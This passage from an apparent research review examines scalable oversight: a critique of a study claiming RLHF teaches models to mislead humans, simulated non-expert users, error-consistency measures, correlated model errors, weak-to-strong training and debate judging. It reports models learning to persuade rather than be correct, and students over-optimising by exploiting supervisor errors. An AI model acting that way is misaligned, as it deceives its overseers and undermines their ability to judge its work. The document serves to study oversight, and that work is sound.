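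In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in that paper's training code. On QuALITY, the reward models never saw the story, so they could not check an argument against it. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the story, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. Since the model could rarely work out the right answer, sounding convincing was almost the only way it could increase its reward.

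Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. On the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. However, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of their critique, they concede that they would be somewhat surprised if this and similar flaws explained most of the effect on that task.

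In a reply on the same forum page, Wen and colleagues defend withholding the story from the reward model as a way to simulate people who have no time to check a long text. But having little time is different from having no access to the text. Bowman and colleagues' participants had only five minutes, yet they asked the assistant for quotations and searched the story to confirm they were real. A supervisor without the story cannot catch an invented quotation this way.

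The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, and the size of the effect on QuALITY is probably inflated. But people from the same pool, with the same time limits, were still wrong more often about one version of a model than about the other, regardless of how that version was produced. An error rate measured on one model's answers may therefore be too low for another's. In the earlier notation, r(x) depends on the model's answer as well as the question, so a fixed set of corrupted labels cannot reproduce this kind of error.

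### Simulated non-experts

Someone who asks a model to build a website may know roughly what they want but not how to specify it. They are in a similar position to the business owner with the contract. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to help such people write a detailed specification. Their system breaks the project into parts and asks mostly multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care, and earlier answers determine what the system asks next.

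Zhou and colleagues used language models to write requirements documents based on real websites, and treated each document as the ground truth for what the user wanted. The score is the share of those requirements that the new specification meets.

DeepSeek-R1 simulated the non-expert user in all 37 cases of the main experiment, and another model did the scoring. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the specification, the score was 0.359 after an open-ended conversation and 0.554 with the new method, an increase of 54%. But Google's own coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, and the new method's increase over that score is only 19%. The new method also scored higher than open-ended conversation when GPT-5 wrote the specification (0.670 compared with 0.503) and when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did (0.618 compared with 0.565).

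Only one real non-expert used the system, on ten cases. The specifications improved as this person answered more questions, but a test with one participant and no comparison with open-ended conversation provides little evidence of how well the method works for people in general.

Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated user by asking human annotators to answer on the user's behalf in 272 exchanges. The annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time. When they agreed, the simulator, DeepSeek-R1, gave the same answer as they did 67.7% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and the gap between the simulator and people is larger than the difference between them, because the simulator disagreed in nearly a third of the cases where people gave the same answer.

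The simulated user was also imitating a lack of knowledge, because DeepSeek-R1 had the full requirements document and instructions to behave like a non-expert. Zhou and colleagues chose it partly because Claude and GPT-5 failed to play the part and would not reply that they did not know or did not care. Any proposal to replace the people in sandwiching with models has to account for the possibility that a model imitating a non-expert makes different mistakes from a real one.

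Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on the weak supervisor's reactions, which Bowman and colleagues did not do. They penalised the model that asks the questions whenever the simulated user replied that it did not care. In a test with GPT-5 writing the specifications, this raised the score from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding rewards from an evaluator that could see the requirements document raised it to 0.659, so the simulated user's reactions alone produced less than a third of the total gain.

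## Whether people, small models and corrupted labels err on the same items

An experimenter can choose the size of a small model so that its accuracy matches that of a group of non-experts, but the two may still get different items wrong. Checking this requires labels from both on the same items, and a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency for this purpose, to compare people with image classifiers. It starts from the observed agreement, the share of items on which two labellers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

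$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two labellers each have 70% accuracy and are both right or both wrong on 80% of items. If their mistakes were unrelated, their expected agreement would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, so their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Out of 100 items, each gets 30 wrong, and they share 20 of those mistakes. An error consistency of 0 would correspond to 9 shared mistakes, and 1 to all 30.

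Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one of two equally accurate labellers copies the other on some share of the items, and is right or wrong independently on the rest, the score equals that share. For example, copying on 52% of the items gives a score of 0.52.

The interpretation does not hold when the accuracies differ. If one labeller has 70% accuracy and the other 90%, they can share at most 10 mistakes per 100 items, and their error consistency cannot exceed 0.41. If one labeller is never wrong, the score is 0 whatever the other does. A low score between a person and a much better model may therefore reflect only the difference in accuracy.

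The score is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items per labeller and an accuracy of around 75%. With 100 questions, as in each condition of the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the interval would be roughly twice as wide, which is too wide to separate a weak overlap from a strong one.

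### Scores for corrupted labels

If an experimenter flips labels at random, the label of an item that another labeller gets wrong is just as likely to be flipped as the label of one it gets right. The corrupted labels and the other labeller therefore agree about as often as their accuracies predict, and their error consistency is close to 0, with any difference due to sampling noise. This is true whether the other labeller is a person, a small model or a second set of random flips.

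For other corruption rules, the score depends on the labeller. The table uses the earlier example, in which the labels are 70% accurate and the ceiling model is 90% accurate. All of the ceiling model's mistakes are among the 30% of items where it is least confident.

| Flipped items | Mistakes shared with the ceiling model, per 100 items | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 0 |
| Longest prompts, if length is unrelated to difficulty | 3 | 0 |
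| Ceiling model least sure | 10 | 0.41 |
| Ceiling model confidently correct | 0 | −0.18 |

Error consistency does not measure how predictable a labeller's failures are, so it does not by itself determine what a student learns. Random flips and flips on the longest prompts both score 0, but a student can learn to copy only the latter.

### Counting which wrong answer

On a multiple-choice question, error consistency counts two labellers as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they chose different options. It also ignores how sure each labeller was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues correct both problems in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement).

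CAPA uses the probability that each labeller gives to each option. The observed agreement on an item is the chance that two answers drawn from these probabilities match, and CAPA averages this over all items. For the expected agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the two labellers give to the correct option. CAPA assumes that unrelated labellers spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, so for questions with k options

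$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar p_1)(1 - \bar p_2)}{k - 1}$$

The final step is the same as for error consistency.

Suppose the two labellers with 70% accuracy are answering four-option questions, and each puts all its probability on one option. They are both right on 60% of the questions and both wrong on 20%. If they choose the same wrong option on half of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on 70% of all questions. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52, so CAPA is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. If they always chose the same wrong option, CAPA would be about 0.58. Error consistency is about 0.52 in both cases. The two measures are identical when there are only two options and each labeller puts all its probability on one.

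Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can be 0 even when two labellers' probabilities are identical. If both give the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on every yes-or-no item, answers drawn from those probabilities would match on 58% of items. This is the chance level, the agreement expected if their errors were independent.

### People and image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Both people and networks are very accurate on ordinary photographs, so most comparisons used harder pictures, including line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

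On images with conflicting shape and texture, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.080 between people and AlexNet, the weak supervisor in the image experiment by Burns and colleagues. AlexNet's labels are easy to obtain and about as inaccurate as the experiment required, but its errors on these images had little in common with people's. Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary photographs, with labels from only two people. They conclude that newer networks had not narrowed the gap between human-network and human-human consistency there either, and the more accurate networks tended to be less consistent with people.

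The networks' mistakes were much more like each other's. On all three sets of altered pictures, two networks shared more mistakes than two people did, after allowing for accuracy. The highest score for shared mistakes, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network with quite different designs.

Later networks are closer to people than earlier ones were, but a gap remains. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 comparison of people with 52 networks on 17 kinds of distorted images. People were still more consistent with each other than the networks were with people. The network most similar to people was trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions. Networks ranked next to each other had overlapping confidence intervals, so many of the differences between networks could be due to chance.

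*LAION-C* (2025) reports scores between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people on a newer set of distorted images, so the near-chance result of 2020 does not hold for every model and image. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.331 between people in the earlier experiment because the images differ.

### Language models share many of their mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of hundreds of models on two leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

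| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | If choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, despite having no publicly stated connection.

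Random choice is a low baseline here because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and even labellers with nothing in common would tend to choose the same ones. The figures also don't show how often two models fail on the same question, which error consistency measures.

In a test on Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. An experimenter who pools labels from several models therefore can't assume the models' mistakes will cancel out, even if the models come from different developers.

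Goel and colleagues examined how this similarity changes as models improve. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models on both benchmarks. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easier ones, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

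This suggests that the choice of a small model may matter more for weak supervision than the choice of a large one, because small models of similar accuracy make less similar mistakes than large ones do. The experiment compared models only within groups of similar accuracy, so it does not show how much a small model's mistakes resemble a large one's.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

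Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. A small model that replaces a human evaluator is therefore likely to miss the mistakes it shares with the model it judges, while a person may miss different ones.

### What a supervisor's similarity says about the student's gain

Before training any students, Goel and colleagues measured how similar each student's mistakes were to its supervisor's. They paired each of four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students with 7 to 9 billion, making 12 pairs. They then trained each pair with the confidence loss on 15 of the language tasks from the original small-model experiments.

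Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so much of the original correlation reflects accuracy. A student that starts out poor at a task has more room to improve and is also likely to differ from a supervisor that has already trained on it. The remaining correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation in gain that accuracy leaves unexplained. It doesn't show that lower similarity causes larger gains, because nobody made a supervisor less similar to its student while keeping its accuracy the same.

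The average accuracies give a clearer picture of where the gains came from.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling | 86.3% |

These averages give a PGR of about 46%. Goel and colleagues also point out that a student could outperform the ceiling model, because the supervisor correctly answers some questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. A student that was right whenever either the supervisor or the ceiling model was right would reach 89.2% accuracy.

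On items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model (a student trained on correct labels) got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. It repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28% or so.

On items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues argue that this success can only have come from the supervisor's knowledge, which is probably too strong. Two copies of a model trained on different sets of correct labels would also make somewhat different mistakes, so some of the 42.2% may be luck. Training a second ceiling model would show how much is luck.

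### Language models and people taking tests

Exams provide the best evidence of how people err on individual questions, because test developers record how many people get each one right and often which wrong options they choose.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models with students on 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. The rate was 52% for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 59% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

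Those figures come from models that saw all the options and chose a letter. When Liu and colleagues instead scored the text of each option separately, the range fell sharply, to between 39% and 44%. So a small model's errors can look more or less human depending on how an experimenter extracts its labels.

It is also hard to compare 59% with human behaviour, because individual students do not always choose the most common wrong option either. Suppose options B, C and D are all wrong, and 30% of students choose B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D. Then 46% of the students who get the question wrong chose B. A model that chose B 59% of the time on this question would be more predictable than a typical student.

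In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same tests to 21 models and estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right. They compared these estimates with how hard the questions were for people in real test sittings.

| Test | Rank correlation between model and human difficulty | Questions that at least 90% of models solved | The same, among the hardest third for people |
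|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On the medical test, questions that were hard for students were barely harder for the models than other questions. Nearly all the mismatches were questions that were hard for people but easy for models. Among the third of questions that people found easiest, no more than 1.3% on any test were answered wrongly by most of the models.

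The correlation on the medical test is low partly because most of the models solved most of the questions, which left few mistakes to compare. A small model as inaccurate as the students might have missed more of the questions they missed, but results pooled across 21 models of very different ability can't show whether it would.

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 models individually, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on American school tests and Cambridge reading questions. They compared the probability each model gave to the correct answer with the share of people who chose it. The correlations were strongest on intermediate-level English reading, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. They were generally weak elsewhere, and for some models they were negative on history questions for nine- and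 ten-year-olds. Neither a model's size nor its family had a clear effect, so smaller models do not seem to match people's difficulties any better than larger ones.

Säuberli and colleagues also found that models poorly reproduced how people's answers were spread across the wrong options. Few did better than a baseline that gave every wrong option the same probability. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, because a model can choose the most common wrong option more often than chance and still give badly wrong estimates of how many people choose each one.

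*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also reports that several human-based measures of difficulty, including experts' ratings, correlate poorly with difficulty for models. The correlations were weakly positive on ARC, a set of school science questions, and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions.

But there is some evidence that models and people find similar items difficult. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which difficulty estimates from the pooled answers of diverse models correlated highly with human ones. A diverse pool may average out each model's peculiarities. An experimenter who uses one small model as the supervisor does not get that benefit.

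When Li and colleagues told strong models to behave like weak students, the models' accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point. This is not a promising alternative, because a model that still answers nearly every question correctly makes too few mistakes to stand in for a struggling student.

### Mathematics and long questions

Burns and colleagues looked for a measure of human difficulty on their language tasks, most of which have no human ratings. They had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier and converted many of these comparisons into scores. They checked the scores against human difficulty levels where they could, and compared them with a weak model's confidence. These measures agreed better on reasoning tasks such as competition mathematics than on some other language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, but Burns and colleagues noted that longer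 questions might be easier for small models because they provide more context.

People and models seem to agree, but only modestly, on which mathematics questions are hard. The correlation on SAT mathematics is 0.39, the highest of the four in the table above. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between 35 models' results on 2,000 mathematics questions and a scale meant to reflect human difficulty. In both cases, many questions that are hard for people are easy for models, or the reverse.

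The finding about long questions is weaker because it relies on GPT-4's ratings of difficulty instead of people's. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a later model, how well its ratings matched human difficulty varied by test. They had a correlation of 0.55 with students' results on SAT mathematics but only 0.19 on the medical test. Small models and people may well differ on long questions, but the evidence mainly shows that small models differ from GPT-4's ratings. For the same reason, it is unclear whether flipping the labels of the longest prompts imitates people's mistakes. Flipping them may put wrong labels on items that a small model would have labelled correctly.

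### The comparison that is still missing

Two labellers can find the same items hard and still make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a small model each have 90% accuracy on the easy half of a test and 50% on the hard half, and their mistakes within each half are unrelated. Each has 70% accuracy overall. They are both right or both wrong on 82% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall, so their error consistency is only 0.19. The exam studies measure difficulty across groups of people, so they provide little evidence about how often one person and one model would be wrong on the same items.

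The strongest evidence comes from image classification, where people and networks labelled the same pictures. The networks of 2020 made clearly different mistakes from people. On exam questions, the items that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for students, most of all in medicine and less in mathematics and reading. But when models answer wrongly, they are more likely than chance to choose the options that mislead students. Randomly flipped labels differ by construction from the errors of both people and models.

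None of these studies compares non-expert supervisors with an equally accurate small model fine-tuned for the task, as in the standard weak-to-strong experiment. Medical students are not laypeople, and students sitting an exam are not judging a model's answers or questioning an assistant. Fine-tuning could also change which items a small model gets wrong. So for the language tasks that experimenters use most, it is still unknown whether a small model's mistakes resemble those of a hurried or inexpert person.

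A direct test would be fairly cheap to run. Several non-experts and several small models of matching accuracy could label the same 1,000 or more items. The experimenter could then compare the error consistency between people and models with that between two people. The score between two people is the baseline because people also err on different items from one another, and no small model can be expected to resemble a person more closely than another person does.

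## Whether results carry over when one kind of supervisor replaces another

Experimenters who work with small models or corrupted labels usually hope to learn something about people. Written out, their reasoning is:

1. A training method improves the student when supervisor A provides the labels.
2. Supervisor B leaves the same capability gap as A.
3. Therefore, the method will improve the student when B provides the labels.

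A result carries over from one kind of supervisor to another only if the gap is the only thing about the supervisor that changes the method's effect. Suppose an experimenter has the supervisor label every item three times and keeps the majority answer. The table applies this method to the three supervisors from the earlier example, each of which is wrong 30% of the time.

| Where the supervisor errs | Wrong labels, asked once | Wrong labels, majority of three |
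|---|---|---|
| With probability 0.3 on every item | 30% | 21.6% |
| Always, on a fixed 30% of items | 30% | 30% |
| With probability 0.6 on a fixed half of the items | 30% | 32.4% |

The method helps with the first supervisor, does nothing for the second and makes the third's labels worse, so an experimenter who tested it only on the first would recommend it.

The second premise also treats the gap as a single number. But a supervisor may have to both write answers for the student to imitate and choose between answers the student has written. A supervisor can be bad at writing answers but good at choosing between them, so two supervisors who match on one job may differ on the other.

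Even if the full conclusion doesn't carry over, a weaker one may. A method might help with both supervisors, but by different amounts. Several methods might keep the same ranking, which is enough for an experimenter who only has to pick one. Or a method might fail in the same way with both supervisors, so a problem found with small models would be worth looking for with people.

### The same training with small models and hurried workers

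*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) comes closest to directly swapping one kind of supervisor for another. The supervisors were small models in most of the experiments and people in the last one. In both cases, the supervisor wrote answers, called demonstrations, which the student learned to imitate, and then chose between pairs of answers over several rounds.

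Ye and colleagues compared two uses for these choices. One, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the student further to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. A penalty, whose strength the experimenter sets, keeps the student close to its starting point.

The other method, iterative label refinement, uses the choices to correct the training data. Each round works as follows:

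1. The experimenter splits the demonstrations in half and trains a copy of the student on each half.
2. Each copy writes new answers to the questions in the half it has not seen.
3. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. If the supervisor prefers the new answer, it replaces the old one, up to a limit of 15% of the data per round.
5. The experimenter trains a new student from scratch on the revised data.

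The split matters because a model tends to repeat mistakes from the demonstrations it trained on, so its answers to those same questions would be less likely to improve the data.

In the small-model experiments, models with 2 or 7 billion parameters supervised students with 7 or 70 billion. The tasks were school mathematics problems, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. Each small model learned to write answers by training on half of the reference answers. It learned to compare answers by training to distinguish reference answers from worse ones written by its earlier checkpoints.

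Students that imitated the small models' answers did better than the small models, but much worse than students trained on the reference answers. Further training with DPO improved them little or made them worse. On the mathematics problems, with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round of DPO to 34.1% after the fourth. Label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and models.

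The small models' choices seem to have been a large part of the problem. When Ye and colleagues replaced them with perfect choices on the mathematics problems, DPO improved the student, even though the student had started from flawed demonstrations. But the small models' choices still had some value, because replacing old answers with new ones without consulting the supervisor made the students worse.

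For the human version, Ye and colleagues hired online workers to write answers to 1,000 general instructions. They asked the workers to spend one to two minutes on each and not to look anything up. Workers also compared pairs of answers, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each pair, and made 1,000 comparisons for each method in each of two rounds. The student was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and GPT-4o scored it by comparing its answers with reference answers.

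Label refinement beat DPO again, but this time DPO improved the student, slowly with a strong penalty and quickly with a weak one, before levelling off. Ye and colleagues found these results most similar to their simulations with unreliable demonstrations and *reliable* comparisons. They conclude that comparing answers to these instructions is fairly easy even in a hurry.

The workers were weak at one job and apparently quite good at the other, while the small models were weak at both. This may be partly because the small models were trained to compare reference answers with their own early attempts, but then had to judge two answers from a larger model.

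The human experiment also changed more than the supervisor. The most similar small-model experiment, on safe instruction-following, used a 7-billion-parameter student and about 5,000 instructions, some of them unsafe. The workers supervised a model ten times larger on 1,000 safe instructions. Ye and colleagues also did not match the workers' accuracy to that of the small models. The experiment therefore shows that label refinement can beat DPO under quite different conditions, but not which difference led to DPO's better results with people.

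Ye and colleagues warn that time pressure may not produce the same mistakes as limited ability, and suggest using harder tasks such as competition mathematics. Some of their workers' mistakes seem to have had little to do with time. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method "random forest", described an unmapped forest in nature. The worker was not allowed to look up the term, so more time would not have helped someone who had never heard of it.

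### When the ranking of methods survives

Replacing the non-expert in a sandwiching experiment with a model would save a lot of time. In 2022, Samuel Bowman, who led the human experiment with the chat assistant described earlier, called this artificial sandwiching and discussed when it is possible. That depends partly on whether people and models benefit from the same kinds of help.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which tested both models and non-expert people as judges. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story they could not read. In a debate, two copies of a model that had read the story argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, one such model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debaters and consultants could quote the story, and software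 marked which quotations were genuine.

| Help for the judge | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate ranked first and consultancy second with both human and model judges, so an experimenter who tested only model judges would have picked the method that worked best for people. The human test used only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy with several model judges on a separate set of 400.

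A finer comparison carried over less well between human and model judges. Khan and colleagues also let judges comment and ask questions during the debate. This made no difference to people's accuracy but lowered that of model judges. An experimenter relying on models would have wrongly concluded that such participation makes human judges less accurate.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides similar evidence from training. It uses simulated annotators to replace the people who compare chatbot answers. These annotators run on models such as GPT-4, which are much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter student, so they are not weak supervisors, but the experiment still tests whether conclusions hold when the supervisor changes. Dubois and colleagues trained students with several methods, once on simulated choices and once on crowd workers' choices, and scored each student with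 the same kind of annotator that had made its training choices.

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings of 11 systems. They had not trained five of these, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so only the scoring changed for those five. For the six they did train, the correlation is 0.94. Only one neighbouring pair changed places, and neither model in it had been trained on anyone's choices. With so few systems, the high correlation mainly shows that four feedback methods stayed in the same order.

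The ranking also depended on how Dubois and colleagues built the annotators. When they used a single GPT-4 prompt instead of a varied and noisy group, the best-scoring method was to generate 1,024 answers and keep the one that a reward model rated highest. This method scored much higher than reinforcement learning under that prompt, but reinforcement learning did better with real people.

### When the size of the gain changes

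A model judge can give a misleading estimate of how large an effect is for people. Khan and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and the model judge, while consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for the model judge. With 47 questions, that 6-point gain could easily be chance. An experimenter who used only the model judge would have thought that consultancy was nearly useless and that debate was ahead of it by 22 points, rather than the 10 points found with people.

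The same 28-point gain closes different shares of the gap to a judge who has read the story, depending on whether the judges are models or people. A model judge with the text scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 62% of the gap for models. For people with the text, Khan and colleagues use a published accuracy of 89%, which would put the share at 97%. They expect the true accuracy to be higher, because they kept only questions that earlier readers with unlimited time had all answered correctly. If people with the text answered every question correctly, the share would be 70%.

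The people also had advantages that the model judges lacked. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. They then practised for five weeks before the test. The difference between the columns therefore reflects selection and practice as well as whether the judges were people or models.

The table shows how much Dubois and colleagues improved on their starting student's win rate, in percentage points. The win rate is how often annotators preferred the student's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

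| Method | Simulated annotators | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best of 1,024 answers | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of many answers | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, and the gain from reinforcement learning is almost identical. But the third method looks nearly useless with people despite looking useful in simulation, and the fourth looks harmful only with people. Each gain is uncertain by two to three points, so chance could explain part of these differences.

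Even for reinforcement learning, the agreement required different settings for human and simulated choices. The penalty that keeps the student near its starting point was 0.02 with human choices and 0.002 with simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues explain that the right value depends on the scale of the reward model's scores and on when training stops. An experimenter who reused the simulated setting with human choices would have applied a penalty ten times too weak by their standard, and might have blamed the method for the result.

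### When a method fails differently

DPO and reinforcement learning share a weakness called over-optimisation. Both train the student to give the answers that the supervisor seems to prefer. This improves the answers at first, but if training goes on too long, the student exploits errors in the supervisor's choices and its answers get worse.

Ye and colleagues found that unreliable choices made over-optimisation more severe. When a small model made the choices, DPO helped only within a narrow range of penalties. A weak penalty led to over-optimisation, and a strong one stopped the student from unlearning the mistakes in its demonstrations. With perfect choices, weaker penalties worked better. The results with workers fell in between. DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then levelled off, which is a milder failure than a decline, though Ye and colleagues suspect over-optimisation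 there too.

Dubois and colleagues found over-optimisation in students trained on human choices but not in students trained on the choices of a single GPT-4 prompt, even though the prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did. A stand-in can therefore match people's rate of agreement without reproducing a failure that occurs under human supervision.

GPT-4 was too consistent to stand in for human annotators. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotator's choice differed from the majority of three others, and found a rate of about 35% for people and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. To imitate people's inconsistency, they used 13 annotators built from different models and prompts, then flipped 25% of the choices at random. This produced over-optimisation, mostly because of the random flips. Without them, win rates kept rising as the number of sampled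 answers grew.

Dubois and colleagues added random flips to simulated choices that already shared some of people's biases. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. For answers containing lists, the rates were 69% and 63%. The flips added the inconsistency that the models' choices lacked. Correct labels with random flips would have the inconsistency but not the biases, so this method need not conflict with the warning by Burns and colleagues that random noise is very unlike human error.

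The match is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Dubois and colleagues tried several rates of label flipping and chose the smallest that produced over-optimisation. Because they tuned the simulation to reproduce a failure already seen with people, the result doesn't show that the simulation would reveal a failure nobody had yet seen with people.

The noisy simulated choices imitated people best but trained a worse model than choices from a consistent GPT-4 prompt. When people judged the trained models, reinforcement learning on the noisy choices gave a win rate of 43%, slightly below the 44% of the model before this training. The GPT-4 prompt gave 50%, and real human choices gave 55%. Experimenters therefore need the noise to predict how a method will behave with people, but would get a better model without it.

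In the debate experiments, human judges were also underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident about the same transcripts. It sometimes reported more than 98% confidence even though swapping the order of the two answers changed its choice. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Confidence is less useful for identifying likely errors when the judge is overconfident. A model is therefore a reasonable replacement for people in choosing between debate and consultancy, but a poor one for testing a procedure that relies on the judge's confidence in this way.

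### A small model that seemed to match people

The strongest claim for a small-model supervisor comes from Tao and Li (2025), who report in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* that preference labels from a model with 125 million parameters can be as useful as human labels, or more so.

Tao and Li started with about 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies for which crowd workers had chosen the better reply. They trained a small model on the workers' choices for half of the pairs, then had it choose the better reply in each of the remaining pairs. They trained one student model on the small model's choices and an identical student on the workers' choices for the same pairs. A larger reward model, trained on other preference data, scored the students' replies.

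A 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 4.84 on average with the small model's labels and 4.63 with the workers'. The small model's labels also gave slightly better results for six other students, with up to 13 billion parameters, and in summarising online posts.

The lead is small compared with the variation between runs and could easily be chance. Across five random splits of the data, the 1.3-billion-parameter students averaged 4.81 and 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. GPT-4 also compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts and preferred each about half the time, so it is safer to conclude that they perform equally well than that one is better.

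No people scored the trained students in either test, and both scoring methods may be biased. GPT-4, for example, was instructed to consider how detailed each reply was, which could favour a student that simply wrote more.

The scoring also changes how weak the supervisor appears. The small model agreed with the crowd workers on only 60.6% of pairs, so its labels are little better than guesses if the workers' choices are treated as the ground truth. But on the 39.4% of pairs where they disagreed, the reward model scored the small model's choice higher 44.3% of the time and the workers' choice higher 55.7% of the time. Measured by the reward model's scores, the small model's labels were therefore only about 4.5 points less accurate than the workers' across all pairs.

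This makes the result much less surprising, because two nearly equal sets of labels produced two nearly equal students. It also helps explain the contrast with the reward-modelling experiments by Burns and colleagues, where PGR was about 10% with plain fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues measured how well the student predicted people's choices. Tao and Li argue that those choices are too unreliable for this to be a good test, so they measure the quality of the student's replies. A small model can therefore look like a poor substitute for people when the student is tested on predicting choices, but a good one when it is tested on the quality of its replies.

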